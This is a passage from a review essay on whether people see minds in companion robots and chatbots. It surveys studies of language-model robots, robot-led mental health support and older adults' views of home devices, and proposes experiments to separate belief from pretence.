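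Surveys about chatbots are harder to interpret. In one that Shevlin cites, about two-thirds of participants put the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences above zero, but that includes anyone who answered "one per cent" and so hardly believes it does. In another, with more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. That is a far larger share than the three in 66 Swedes who thought that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. But the questions were so different that the gap may have nothing to do with robots having bodies and chatbots lacking them.

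### A test for belief and pretence

Shevlin's signs suggest an experiment with people who have lived with a companion robot for some months and have called it sad without prompting. The experiment would begin when the robot hangs its head and answers slowly. An interviewer would ask each owner what she meant by "sad", offer her all four meanings in plain words, and ask separately about the machine and the character.

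A technician would then show her that a worn motor had made the head droop and a weak connection had slowed the speech. An owner who literally believed the robot was sad has lost her evidence, so she should withdraw the remark or look for other signs. An owner who was using "sad" as shorthand should drop the word, because it no longer helps her predict what will raise the robot's head. But an owner who was talking about a character can accept everything the technician says and still call the robot sad. Continuing to call it sad after seeing the fault would therefore suggest pretence, unless she also expected comforting the robot to work better than replacing the motor.

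In the last step, the robot would have to spend a night in a locked storeroom, and its owner could give up part of her fee to have someone sit with it. Nobody would tell her how the night went. If she believes the robot would be lonely, she has a reason to pay, and if she is undecided, she may pay a little to be safe. Someone who only enjoys the robot as a character would gain nothing by paying, because she wouldn't see the scene.

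Payment alone would not prove that owners believe the robot has a mind, because people make sacrifices for things they are fond of, as the soldiers did for their mine-disposal robot. The researchers would make the same offer for a soft toy that each owner had kept for as long as the robot and liked as much. If owners paid as much for the toy's company as for the robot's, affection would be enough to explain the payments.

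## Does a more capable robot seem to have more of a mind?

Surveys that compare very different machines give some support to the idea that people see more of a mind in a robot that can do more. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes one in which respondents attributed the least experience to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the least agency to Beam, a robot for video calls, and the most of both to the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas. But they thought Sophia and Atlas had less agency than a frog and less experience than a human fetus. Sophia and Atlas also look far more human than a Roomba, so the survey can't separate the effect of what a robot can do from the effect of how it looks. A better test would use the same robot throughout and change only how capable it is.

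### Three language models, three faces

Volf and Frederiksen (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*, attempted such a test with three versions of the Qwen3-VL language model, which had 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Larger models of the same family are usually more capable. Each version spoke through an animated face on a laptop, which blinked, smiled and used a camera to follow the participant. All three had the same instructions to be friendly, funny and social, and to keep replies under two sentences unless the user asked for detail.

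Nineteen people aged 18 to 58 talked to each face for two minutes about whatever they liked. After each conversation they rated the robot on seven-point scales for qualities such as intelligence, understanding, humour and speed of response. At the end they ranked the three robots by enjoyment, naturalness, intelligence and humour. The researchers randomised the order in which people met the models. They also gave each model a differently coloured face so that people could remember which was which, but each model had the same colour for every participant.

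People showed no significant overall preference for the largest model in any of the four rankings, and their ratings of the three models overlapped heavily. Slowness probably doesn't explain this, since the largest model took 2.3 seconds to produce a reply in a separate timing test, compared with 2.0 for the smallest and 2.7 for the middle one.

Some participants may have been more sensitive to the difference than others. How often people used AI correlated with where they ranked the largest model for intelligence (−0.62), and Volf and Frederiksen think this suggests that experienced users notice differences in capability that others miss. They call the analysis exploratory, and with 19 participants the result is only suggestive.

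The experiment is weak evidence about companion robots. A larger model has few chances to do better in two minutes of small talk, especially when it has to keep its replies short. Its advantage might appear only when a user returns to something she said half an hour ago, or asks for help with a complicated problem. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, so it may have missed a smaller one. If people thought one model's colour looked friendlier or cleverer, that could also have hidden another model's advantage. A face on a laptop can't touch anyone or move around a room, so these results may apply better to chatbots with faces than to physical robots.

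### Intelligence is not the same as a mind

Even a clear result would only have shown how intelligent the robots seemed. People can think a chess computer is brilliant without thinking it enjoys winning. Volf and Frederiksen asked about intelligence and understanding, which concern agency rather than experience. They didn't ask whether the robots could feel or want anything.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. People found the more competent chatbots more useful and more trustworthy, but competence did not predict how humanlike the chatbots seemed. Warmth did, and so did cognitive empathy, which is the ability to grasp what someone else is feeling. These effects were stronger when people talked about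 personal matters, such as their relationships, than about objective topics.

If the same is true of robots, a better language model will make a robot seem more like a person only if the user experiences the improvement as warmth or understanding. An owner who wants to talk about a quarrel with her son might notice that the robot seems warmer or more understanding, but she might not care that it has also become better at arithmetic.

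### Four weeks with a humanoid robot

In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*, Mauliana, Ashok and colleagues (2025) gave people more time to form an impression. Thirteen students in Germany (two others dropped out) talked once a week for four weeks with an Ameca, a humanoid robot with a very expressive face. The robot used Flan-T5-Large, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on everyday conversations. It kept a file on each student and began the second session by summarising the first. In the third session, it changed the subject whenever a topic had lasted more than six turns. In the fourth, it said this was their last meeting and asked how the student felt.

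The students rated the robot from 1 to 7 before each session:

| Average rating | Before session 1 | Before session 2 | Before session 3 | Before session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 4.42 | 4.67 | 4.38 | 4.40 |
| Agency | 5.17 | 5.33 | 5.15 | 5.06 |
| Animacy | 3.08 | 3.27 | 4.38 | 4.85 |
| Disturbance | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.62 |

On this questionnaire, agency means seeming self-reliant, rational, intentional and intelligent; animacy means seeming alive, natural, real and humanlike; and disturbance means seeming creepy or weird. Only animacy changed significantly over the three conversations, with the robot coming to seem more alive to the students. They already thought it had a good deal of agency before they first talked to it, and that changed little, as did how creepy they found it.

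Animacy ratings rose most after the second session, when the robot first recalled an earlier conversation. Its memory may have made it seem more alive, although the students rated what it said in that session lower than in any other. They may also have been getting used to the robot, and we can't tell which explanation is right without a comparison group whose robot had no memory. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the study shows how impressions change as people get to know a robot, not as the robot becomes more capable.

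Several faults made the robot seem not to understand. It often misheard complicated or accented English, particularly when trying to identify the student, and participants said these errors made its answers confusing. When it looked up information, it took 6 to 15 seconds to reply. Some students complained that it would "insist on discussing the same topic" or bring up things they knew nothing about. Others noticed that it looked around the room instead of at them, or made faces that didn't fit the conversation. Average conversation length fell from 20 minutes in the first session to 12 in the third, then recovered to nearly 16 in the last. Mauliana and colleagues attribute the drop to technical problems and fatigue, although the third session was also when the robot began changing the subject.

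These faults seem to have lowered the students' opinion of the robot's competence more than their willingness to see it as someone to talk to. One comment compared its answers to those of a child of four or five, who understands less than an adult but still has a mind. Asked what they could have done better, the students suggested preparing topics, speaking in longer sentences and being patient with the delays. They were learning how to talk to this particular robot, much as the third view would predict.

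### A cat with a screen on its collar

People also find meaning in robots that can't talk. For *What Does a Meow Mean?*, researchers fitted an inexpensive robot cat with a collar that had coloured lights and a small screen for icons, such as pills or a glass of water. They showed online animations of the cat to 315 people over 65 and asked them to imagine living with it. The animations covered nine situations. In some the cat signalled a need, such as a game or a battery charge, and in others it responded to its owner, for example when she petted it. Everyone saw the lights, and one group also got both sounds and icons, another got just the icons, and a third got just the sounds.

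Participants wrote down what they thought the cat was trying to communicate. They understood it better with icons alone than with both icons and sounds. Median accuracy across the nine situations was 70% with icons alone, 62% with both, and 41% with sounds alone. Sounds worked well when the cat was responding to its owner. For example, 88% of the people who had only the sounds understood the cat when it purred as she petted it. Participants also did better the second time they went through the situations, though nobody had told them the right answers.

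People can read these signals correctly without seeing a mind in the cat. They can understand a picture of pills on a collar the way they would understand a label on a box. The question was also leading, because asking what the cat "might be trying to communicate" assumes that it was trying to communicate something.

The designers meant the robot cat to say hello when its owner picked it up, but only 7% of people who got the full signals understood it as a greeting. Most thought the cat was enjoying itself, which the designers later agreed was the better interpretation. People had described a simple robot as having a pleasant feeling that its designers had not intended to express. They may have been speaking figuratively, but the robot prompted this description without language or a memory. Participants were only mildly keen on the cat, giving it about 6 out of 10 for how much they liked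 it and wanted one, though people can benefit from robots that adapt very little.

### What researchers usually measure

The studies of the three faces and the Ameca share limitations common in this area of research. Of the 86 studies of LLM-driven robots that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 58 included laboratory experiments and only 17 took a robot into the field. Seventy used questionnaires and 29 used interviews. Wang and colleagues observe that most of the evidence comes from brief encounters, which can't show how people's trust in a robot or the role they give it changes once it is part of a household. Much of the research isn't about companion robots either. Thirty-one of the studies used functional machines such as robot arms, 39 used humanoids, and two used robots shaped like animals.

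The choice of measures is a bigger problem for the question of perceived mind. Thirty studies measured perceived intelligence and 19 measured anthropomorphism, often with the same general questionnaire. Wang and colleagues sort the measures into nine categories, none of which is mind perception. Some of the 65 studies that measured an aspect of how users perceived or related to the robot may have asked about it. But no category covers how users explain a robot's behaviour or whether they believe it has the mental states they describe. A study can therefore find that an LLM makes a robot seem smarter and more pleasant to talk to without testing whether users think it can feel lonely.

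### Evidence for each kind of complexity

Open-ended language affects what people think of a robot. Wang and colleagues report that people rate LLM-driven robots as more intelligent because of their better dialogue. This is compatible with Volf and Frederiksen's result, because replacing a script with a language model is a much bigger change than replacing a small model with a larger one. In *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a single conversation with a humanoid robot changed how pleasant, creepy and approachable people found it. How interesting and natural they found the conversation predicted whether they wanted to talk to the robot again, but these changes did not. People can like talking to a robot more without seeing more of a mind in it, so neither finding settles whether language increases mind perception.

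There is better experimental evidence that memory matters, although it mostly concerns warmth. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) asked people for six personal details, including their favourite comfort food, and loaded the answers into the memory of a humanoid robot head called Kim. A week later, 43 of them watched two videos of Kim answering the same six prompts. In one, Kim suggested ordering a pizza, while in the other it might suggest ramen and add that the participant had called this their go-to comfort meal. Participants rated the robot that remembered as 0.60 standard deviations more sociable and no more disturbing. But they had given their details in a questionnaire rather than to Kim, so they may have been responding to personalised answers rather than to a robot that remembered them.

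Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used videos in *M2HRI*. Fifteen people watched two small humanoid robots, with and without long-term memory, talk to someone. They thought the robots with memory were more aware of the person's preferences. They also thought the interaction was more natural with memory, but this difference was smaller. Awareness of someone's preferences is closer to having a mind than warmth is, but a shop's website can also seem aware of them without seeming to have a mind.

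A user's relationship with a machine can also affect how good its memory seems. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people's interactions with an AI over several sessions, so it is only indirect evidence about robots. When people felt more familiar with the AI, enjoyed a session more or told it more about themselves, they later thought it remembered more. An owner who is fond of her robot may therefore notice when it remembers and overlook when it forgets.

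The evidence about autonomous action is mixed. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, had 34 people ask a two-armed robot for information and decide whether to hand it a package. A language model chose the robot's words for half of the participants, and a hidden person typed them for the other half. Each participant met the robot in two modes. It approached them by itself and followed their head movements in one, and stayed still except for its arm in the other. Participants correctly identified whether an AI or a person was in control in 71 of 136 judgements, which is no better than guessing. They answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, whichever was in control, and it made no difference whether the robot had approached them.

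Participants didn't think a robot that moved by itself was any more likely to be controlled by a person. However, they knew the test was about whether a person controlled the robot, which is a separate question from whether it seems to have a mind of its own. By contrast, Wang and colleagues describe a finding that users who can program a robot's behaviour in fine detail tend to see it as a tool and find it less intelligent and less socially present. Independence may matter more when the user would otherwise be controlling the robot. The studies also provide little evidence about initiative in companionship, such as a robot that starts a conversation because its owner has been quiet all morning.

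A robot's body shapes what people expect of it before they have interacted with it. In *Singing the Body Electric*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024) used pictures of 165 social robots, each rated by about 30 people. They trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from the robots' physical features, such as their height and whether they had a mouth, and from the images themselves. The model predicted people's expectations about touch much better than their ratings of warmth and competence. Compared with guessing the average every time, the best versions reduced the prediction error by about three-quarters for touch and about a third for warmth and competence.

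In one experiment, touching a robot seems to have changed people's relationship with it without changing how much they thought it could think or feel. *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026) compared the answers of 30 of its participants before and after they touched a humanoid robot. The average rating for agency and experience was 3.05 both times, but participants felt closer to the robot afterwards, and nine of the 30 changed their minds about its social role.

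### Raised expectations and disappointment

One view of sense-making predicts that a more capable robot will seem to have more of a mind, because mental explanations predict its behaviour better and its workings are harder to follow. A competing prediction is that people will expect too much of a capable robot and then be disappointed.

People do expect too much of robots. Dennler and colleagues cite a study by Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa in which people expected robots that could speak to be better at handling objects, although the two abilities are unrelated. Thellman and Ziemke call a related mismatch the perceptual belief problem, which *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* describes as the gap between what a robot can perceive and understand and what people think it can. For example, a robot that asks a sensible question about a photograph may not be able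 to see who is in the room.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues argue that such gaps are worse for robots than for chatbots. A humanoid body makes people expect social abilities, so a humanoid that forgets an earlier conversation may seem less socially competent than a machine that looks less human. They base this on earlier research, as their own experiment didn't include a chatbot. Dennler and colleagues add that people are less likely to adopt robots that don't meet their expectations.

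But people can be disappointed with a robot and still see a mind in it. Suppose a robot has asked a woman about her son by name for weeks, and then one evening asks who he is. She may trust it and talk to it less. She may also say that it wasn't listening, or feel hurt that it has forgotten him, and in both cases she is treating the robot as something that could have paid attention. Or the lapse may convince her that the robot was only ever a machine.

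The students who talked to the Ameca showed more of the first pattern. They complained about its hearing, memory and delays, yet their ratings of its agency barely fell, and it seemed more alive to them by the end. With only 13 people, this is weak evidence against the idea that faults generally make a robot seem mindless. In a pilot study with 15 people, the smaller of two language models seemed more intelligent. Volf and Frederiksen suggest that faults can even help, and speculate that users took some of the smaller model's odd replies for deliberate wit. The pilot can't confirm this, because only the smaller model had been trained to follow instructions.

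The robot's previous performance probably affects how people explain a failure. If a robot has never remembered anything, its owner has no reason to think it forgot her son because it doesn't care. Once it has remembered him for weeks, she knows it can, and a lapse looks more like a lack of effort than a lack of ability. Greater capability could therefore make people both more likely to explain failures in mental terms and more disappointed by them. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much of a mind people see in the robot separately from how satisfied they are with it, both before and after a failure.

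What people hear about a machine can also change what they expect of it, even when its abilities stay the same. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) cites studies suggesting that expectations affect how competent a robot seems, and that explanations of its behaviour work better when they help people form accurate expectations. Dennler and colleagues describe an experiment in which Khadpe and colleagues presented the same chatbot as similar to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager or a trained professional. The comparison changed how warm and competent the chatbot seemed and whether people wanted to keep using it. Similarly, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites a finding that people attributed more of a mind to a robot after merely imagining someone treating it kindly.

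## Mental health support: how much depends on the user's interpretation?

Suppose the woman whose robot fell silent gets it working again, finishes telling it about the quarrel with her son, and feels better. The robot may have helped by asking a good question or answering kindly. She may feel better because she sees the robot as someone who understands her. Or putting the quarrel into words may have been enough, in which case talking to a tape recorder would have helped as much. Several research teams have found that people feel better after talking to a robot regularly, but few of their studies can show why.

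### Ten conversations with Pepper

In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) had 39 adults in Britain talk to a Pepper robot ten times over five weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The participants joined from home over Zoom, usually for five to ten minutes. Pepper asked about their day or week, then asked two questions on a topic such as work, money, friends or health. A hidden researcher listened and pressed buttons to trigger prewritten lines, though Pepper seemed to be answering by itself. The replies were short and general, such as "I see", "I am happy to hear that" or "This sounds very challenging".

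People gave longer answers as the weeks went by. In the researchers' statistical model, the average rose from about 46 words in the first session to about 90 in the tenth. On seven-point scales, participants' mood averaged 5.35 before a conversation and 5.75 after it, and their loneliness fell by about half a point over the whole study. Stress did not change reliably between the fifth session and the tenth.

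Participants also came to see more of a mind in Pepper. They rated its agency and experience from 0 to 100 after each session, and from the first session to the last, agency rose by about 9 points and experience by about 16. Pepper's abilities stayed the same, so a robot can seem to have more of a mind without becoming more capable. Ratings for experience were above 50 from the start, which is unusually high for a machine, though these ratings don't show that anyone believed Pepper could feel.

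The experiment also tested whether the subject of the conversation matters. Pepper asked one randomly chosen group about life in the pandemic and the other about the same topics in general. The pandemic group told Pepper no more than the other group did, but reported more loneliness and stress. A robot that asks about painful subjects may therefore make people feel worse, at least for a while. The evidence is weak because nobody measured the groups' stress before the conversations.

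### Feeling known by a robot that barely adapts

In *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing*, Laban, Spitale and colleagues (2025) report that participants said Pepper seemed to get to know them over time. Yet Pepper had adapted very little. From the second session it used the name each person had given, but the researchers had randomly assigned the topics before the study began, and its replies always came from the same list.

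Developers are now adding memory and language models to robots partly so that users will feel understood. If people can feel known without these features, their own interpretation must account for part of that feeling. Someone who has spent five weeks describing her job, her health and her friendships remembers what she said, and may assume that her listener does too. Laban and colleagues conclude that adaptation is optional, and suggest that people give meaning to a robot's behaviour, especially when it meets a need they have.

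However, Pepper's operator was a person who could follow what participants said and decide when the robot should sound sorry. Participants who felt understood were therefore partly right, though it was the operator who understood them. The 2023 paper suggests that a robot could easily give such broad replies automatically. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test an automated robot, and one that said "That's amazing" to someone describing a bereavement could quickly destroy the impression of being understood.

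Axelsson and colleagues consulted wellbeing coaches about robot design. Users wanted the robot to adapt, but the coaches wanted to limit how far it could change its wording because they worried that established exercises might work less well if the robot rephrased them.

### Caregivers and students

In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) repeated the Pepper experiment with 34 informal caregivers, who look after a relative or friend, usually without pay. Most had been caregivers for at least three years. Caregivers often hide their worries to protect the person they look after, so a regular chance to talk about themselves might help them more than it helps other people.

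The main results were similar. The caregivers' answers grew longer, and Pepper seemed to have more agency and experience. The caregivers' mood averaged 4.90 before a conversation and 5.24 after it. Their loneliness fell by about as much as in the first experiment. Their stress was 0.42 points below its starting level in the fifth session and 0.24 points below in the tenth.

The caregivers' sense of burden did not change, which is unsurprising because Pepper did none of the caring. Caregivers also answered questions about nine ways of coping with difficult events. By the end, they accepted their situation more, saw it more positively and blamed other people less, each by about 0.3 on a five-point scale. The other six did not change reliably. Two of the three changes only just reached statistical significance, and with nine tests, some of these changes may be due to chance.

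Pepper mostly listened, whereas *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) tested a robot that prompted people to think differently about their experiences, a technique called cognitive reappraisal. Twenty-one university students had five sessions with QTrobot, a childlike humanoid, in familiar places such as their halls of residence. In each session, the robot asked about two positive matters and one negative one, and used GPT-3.5 to respond to the students' answers and suggest other ways to look at what had happened. Laban and colleagues report that students said more and showed more positive facial expressions as a session went on, and in response to the robot's suggestions. This is better evidence than the Pepper studies that what a robot says matters, although people might also cheer up because the conversation moves from a problem towards a solution.

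Laban, Chiang and Gunes (2025), in *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed*, analysed the same students' loneliness and stress. Between the first session and the fifth, loneliness fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale and stress by about a quarter of a point. These changes are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Students completed the questionnaires only twice, which gives at most 42 scores for each measure, but the analysis counted 753 observations.

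Lonelier students talked to QTrobot more about friendship and shared experiences, while less lonely students talked more about their studies and personal development. Laban and colleagues suggest that people may use the robot as a "projection space" to express what they lack. A student could do this without seeing the robot as a friend, just as she could write about loneliness in a diary.

We can't tell what a language model adds by comparing QTrobot with Pepper, because the studies also differed in other ways. QTrobot talked to students in person and taught them a technique, whereas Pepper talked to a wider range of adults on a screen. Neither study included a group without a robot, so we don't know how much people's loneliness would have changed anyway.

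### Coaches and companions

*A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being*, an eight-week study of 70 people by Jeong and colleagues, did include a comparison group. Some participants lived with a robot that had only an assistant's skills. Others had a robot coach that also taught exercises from positive psychology, which encourages people to notice what is good in their lives. The rest had a robot companion that delivered the same exercises in a supportive way, more like a peer.

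The companion was best at building a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between a helper and a client, including trust and agreement on goals. Laban and colleagues add that it did more than the coach to improve people's wellbeing and their readiness to change. The difference between coach and companion can't be due to the exercises, which were the same, or simply to having a new robot at home. This makes the study the best evidence here that a robot's role affects how much it helps.

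Even so, a role includes what the robot says and how it says it, so a user might respond better to the companion's warmer manner while regarding both robots as machines. To show that her interpretation made the difference, researchers would have to keep the robot's behaviour the same and change only what she thought it was. The same problem arises in Bickmore and Picard's month-long experiment, which used an on-screen character rather than a robot. According to *Perceived human-robot relational structures*, people trusted the character more when it remembered personal details and showed empathy than when it kept to its task.

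Spitale and colleagues had employees of a technology company do positive psychology exercises with a robot coach, either QTrobot or the more machine-like Misty. The employees liked Misty better and felt more connected to it, so a more humanlike body doesn't always help people bond with a robot. In their later study, 17 employees worked with an autonomous robot coach, and their wellbeing improved over four weeks. Laban and colleagues take such results to mean that a robot doesn't have to be a companion to be useful. They also think coaches in workplaces and public spaces are more practical than a companion in every home, because suitable robots are expensive and few are on the market.

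People may not accept the role that designers choose for a robot. When Axelsson and colleagues used robots to lead group mindfulness sessions in a public café, participants saw them variously as a social entity, a guiding voice or a focal point. Someone who uses a robot as a focal point, as she might use a candle, doesn't need to believe it has a mind. If she benefits as much as someone who sees it as a social being, the benefit probably comes from the exercise.

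It is also unclear what a therapeutic alliance with a robot is. With a human therapist, both sides can care about the goals they agree on. Laban and colleagues warn that the empathy users see in a robot often reflects what they project onto it rather than what it can do. A user who scores high on an alliance questionnaire might believe that the robot cares about her, or she might simply trust the exercises and the professionals who chose them, much as the depiction theory would suggest.

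### A robot that asks about depression

For some purposes, it might be better if people did not see a mind in the robot. Someone who fears being judged may find it easier to tell a machine than a person that she feels worthless. In a study by Nomura and colleagues, people with high social anxiety felt less anxious when they expected to interact with a robot rather than a person. This advantage might shrink if they came to see the robot as more like a person. But people don't always open up more to robots. In earlier work by Laban and colleagues, they told a human more than they told a humanoid robot.

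In *Perceptions of the Furhat social robot administering a mental health assessment*, Tsvetkova (2026) had Furhat, a robot with an expressive face, ask ten young adults in Bulgaria the 21 questions of a standard questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress in the past week. They could answer aloud or on a touchscreen. Afterwards they rated the robot's warmth and competence and how uncomfortable it made them, and said whether they would trust it to give them another questionnaire. Tsvetkova sees potential for such robots as assistants in mental health assessment.

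The pilot can't show whether people answer a robot honestly. Tsvetkova studied what participants thought of the robot and didn't analyze their answers about depression and anxiety. They had also been her students, and everyone she invited agreed to take part, so they may have been polite about the robot. All ten said their mental health was normal, so few of them had much to hide. A better test would give the same questions on paper and through the robot to people with symptoms, and compare both sets of answers with a clinician's interview.

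### Why people might feel better

Putting feelings into words, which psychologists call affect labelling, can make them less intense. Laban and colleagues use this to distinguish two ways talking to Pepper could have helped the caregivers. The caregivers may have needed its sympathetic replies, or only an occasion to speak. The second would explain why such limited replies were good enough. But Laban and colleagues also cite two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from talking to a robot than from writing in a journal or on social media. This could be because the robot adds something or because speaking aloud helps more than writing.

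A robot's behavior affects how much people say to it. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), participants whose robot gave small signs of attention and also responded to what they had said spoke the most. Those whose robot gave only the small signs spoke less, and those whose robot did neither spoke the least. But people can talk for longer without feeling any better, so this result doesn't show that the robot's behavior improved how they felt.

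A friendly behaviour can also fail if people doubt the motive behind it. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot working with people on a shared task tried to encourage them to talk about themselves by describing its supposed conversations with others. People rated this robot as a worse teammate than one that disclosed less. One participant felt it was "trying to trick me into talking".

Attention from the researchers is another possible cause. In the 2023 Pepper experiment, the researcher who ran the sessions also sent each participant a personal message shortly before every conversation. Participants had a regular appointment and were paid to talk about their own lives. This attention may have been especially welcome to the caregivers, who said they were pleased that something was finally asking about their own wellbeing instead of the wellbeing of the person they cared for.

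Novelty could also make conversations with a robot enjoyable for a while. Laban and colleagues argue against this explanation because caregivers spoke more over time, but they accept that five weeks may be too short to rule it out. *The robot that stayed* describes a nine-week school trial in which children played less with a humanoid robot as it became familiar, and another study in which toddlers' interest faded after about two months. Croes and Antheunis found that people's feelings of friendship towards the chatbot Mitsuku declined within three weeks. The Pepper results show that a robot can hold people's interest for longer than three weeks, but not that it can do so for a year.

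Feeling better may also lead people to see more in the robot. Laban and colleagues suggest that people who find a robot helpful may judge it more favourably, however little it adapts to them. For example, a caregiver might sleep better and quarrel less because the person she cares for has had an easier month, but credit the improvement to Pepper being a good listener.

In both Pepper experiments, people's mood improved about as much from before to after a conversation in late sessions as in early ones, even though Pepper had come to seem more capable of thinking and feeling. This is some evidence that the improvement doesn't depend much on how much of a mind people see in the robot. It isn't conclusive, because fading novelty could have cancelled out a growing benefit from the relationship.

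Even if talking to a robot helps, talking to another person may help more. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* cites a two-week experiment with 296 first-year students in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness and improved mood less than talking to another student did. The experiment used a chatbot, so a robot might do better or worse.

### A trial that would separate the explanations

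A trial could distinguish between most of these explanations by adding one component at a time. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups and ask everyone about their mood, loneliness and stress equally often.

| Group | What participants do twice a week |
|---|---|
| Contact only | Receive friendly messages from a researcher and fill in questionnaires |
| Recorder | Also answer personal questions aloud, alone, into a recorder |
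| Simple robot | Answer the same questions when a robot asks them, and hear short, general replies |
| Listening robot | Answer the same questions, and hear replies that take up what they have said |

If speaking alone explains the benefit, the recorder group should improve more than the contact group, and about as much as the robot groups. If people with the simple robot improve more than those with the recorder, the robot's presence adds something. If people with the listening robot improve more than those with the simple one, that would show that its replies matter. Both robots should run without a hidden operator, so that nobody benefits from a human listener.

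To test the effect of interpretation, the researchers would show half the people in each robot group how the robot produces its replies and what it stores. The other half would get an equally long and accurate talk about its battery and motors. The robot would behave the same way for both halves. The researchers would then ask participants what they took the robot to be, with separate questions about the machine and the character. If the demonstration made people see less of a mind in the robot but they benefited as much as the other half, the benefit would not depend on seeing a mind in it.

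The trial should last at least six months, to see whether the robots keep any advantage over the recorder once they are no longer new. Participants would also report good and bad news in their lives. If the robot seemed more understanding to participants in weeks when they had passed an exam or made up with a relative, their good feelings would be affecting how they judged it. The differences between groups might be small, so the trial would need hundreds of people rather than the few dozen in the Pepper experiments.

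### When the conversations stop

Laban and colleagues report that participants in the first Pepper experiment asked for more meetings, that many missed the robot and that some were sad to stop. The caregivers also showed some attachment. After a study by Spitale and colleagues ended, children who had done language activities with a robot asked their therapists where it was.

Laban and colleagues see signs of dependence in this, and worry that taking a robot away could harm people's mental health. But participants may have missed a pleasant routine, or being asked about their day, without depending on the robot. The researchers did not follow them for long enough to find out whether they felt lonelier without Pepper than they had before the study. Longer follow-up would also show whether planning the end of a robot's use makes stopping easier.

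Attachment is a concern even while a robot is still available. Laban and colleagues warn that caregivers who rely on a robot whenever they are upset may stop practising ways of calming themselves. They suggest using such robots in public settings under professional supervision rather than at home. This would limit people's time with the robot but would also make it harder to reach caregivers who can't easily leave the house.

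When the Pepper experiments ended, the researchers told participants that a person had been choosing the robot's replies. Participants who had thought that Pepper itself understood them might feel foolish or deceived, while those who had enjoyed a chance to talk might not mind. Asking participants before and after this explanation how much they missed Pepper would have shown how far their attachment depended on what they thought the robot was.

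### Most participants were not patients

Most of the people in these studies were not receiving treatment for a mental illness. The first Pepper experiment recruited only people with no known mental disability, and the caregivers were under strain but took part because of their caring role, not a diagnosis. The others were mainly students and employees, and Spitale and colleagues screened their participants with questionnaires about depression and anxiety. A rise of less than half a point in the mood of people who are mostly well doesn't show that a robot can treat depression or an anxiety disorder. These studies also don't show that a robot would respond safely to someone who is thinking of suicide, or that people with psychosis would interpret it the way these participants did.

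Clinical use would require randomised trials, and some researchers have begun running them. Robinson and colleagues ran a small one in which a humanoid robot taught young adults a short breathing exercise. They mainly tested whether such a trial was practical, and participants found the exercise moderately useful. Laban and colleagues conclude that social robots are not ready for formal clinical roles and should support human professionals rather than replace them.

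The participants in the two Pepper experiments also differ from the main users of companion robots. The oldest was 63, and more than nine in ten lived with other people. A woman who lives alone may have more to gain from telling a robot about her son, because she has fewer people to tell. She may also find it harder to stop, and she has nobody at home to notice if she gets worse.

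## Companionship: what do people take a robot companion to be, and does it matter?

Someone can feel better after talking to a robot twice a week and still not think of it as a companion. A companion is also there when there is nothing much to discuss. In 1987, the psychologist Karen Rook defined companionship as leisure and other activities that people share mainly for enjoyment. By this definition, a friend who comes round to watch television is a companion even if she never helps with anything. A robot can sit in the room while its owner watches television, but whether they are sharing the activity may depend on what the owner thinks the robot is.

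### Tool, pet, carer or warden

Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, looked for the categories that older people themselves use. In Manchester, they seated thirteen people aged 60 to 70 in front of a panoramic virtual living room, where each tried two of four simulated devices. House was a voice with no visible body, Alexa was a smart speaker, Kitty was a robot cat and Ziggy was a humanoid robot. All four had the same abilities. They answered questions about medicine and sleep and raised topics unprompted, such as how often the participant had been to the bathroom.

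Participants' comments suggested four roles. These differed in whether people were willing to have a social or emotional relationship with the device and whether they felt it left them in charge of their own lives.

| | Seems to limit the user's independence | Seems to preserve the user's independence |
|---|---|---|
| User is open to a relationship | Carer (Kitty, Ziggy) | Pet (Kitty, Alexa) |
| User is not open to a relationship | Warden (Ziggy, House) | Tool (Alexa, House) |

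Every device appears in two roles, so its body did not determine what people took it to be. One participant called Ziggy "a remote carer" who had her best interests at heart, while another found it "threatening because you don't know what he's going to do". Peter, aged 69, expected to be more autonomous with Kitty than with Alexa, although the two could do exactly the same things.

These roles have little to do with how much of a mind a device seems to have. A device seen as a warden may seem to think and plan at least as well as one seen as a pet, but people dislike it because it watches them and tells them what to do. The same reminder to drink water can therefore sound kind to one person and like nagging to another.

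The framework describes first impressions of simulated devices that participants never lived with. The interviewers also asked participants to define their "relationship" with each device, which assumes that a relationship existed. The study therefore doesn't show how many older people would see a real robot in each role, or for how long. For example, a woman might treat her robot as a pet for months, then see it as a warden when she learns that her niece receives a report on her sleep.

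### A week with a robot on the desk

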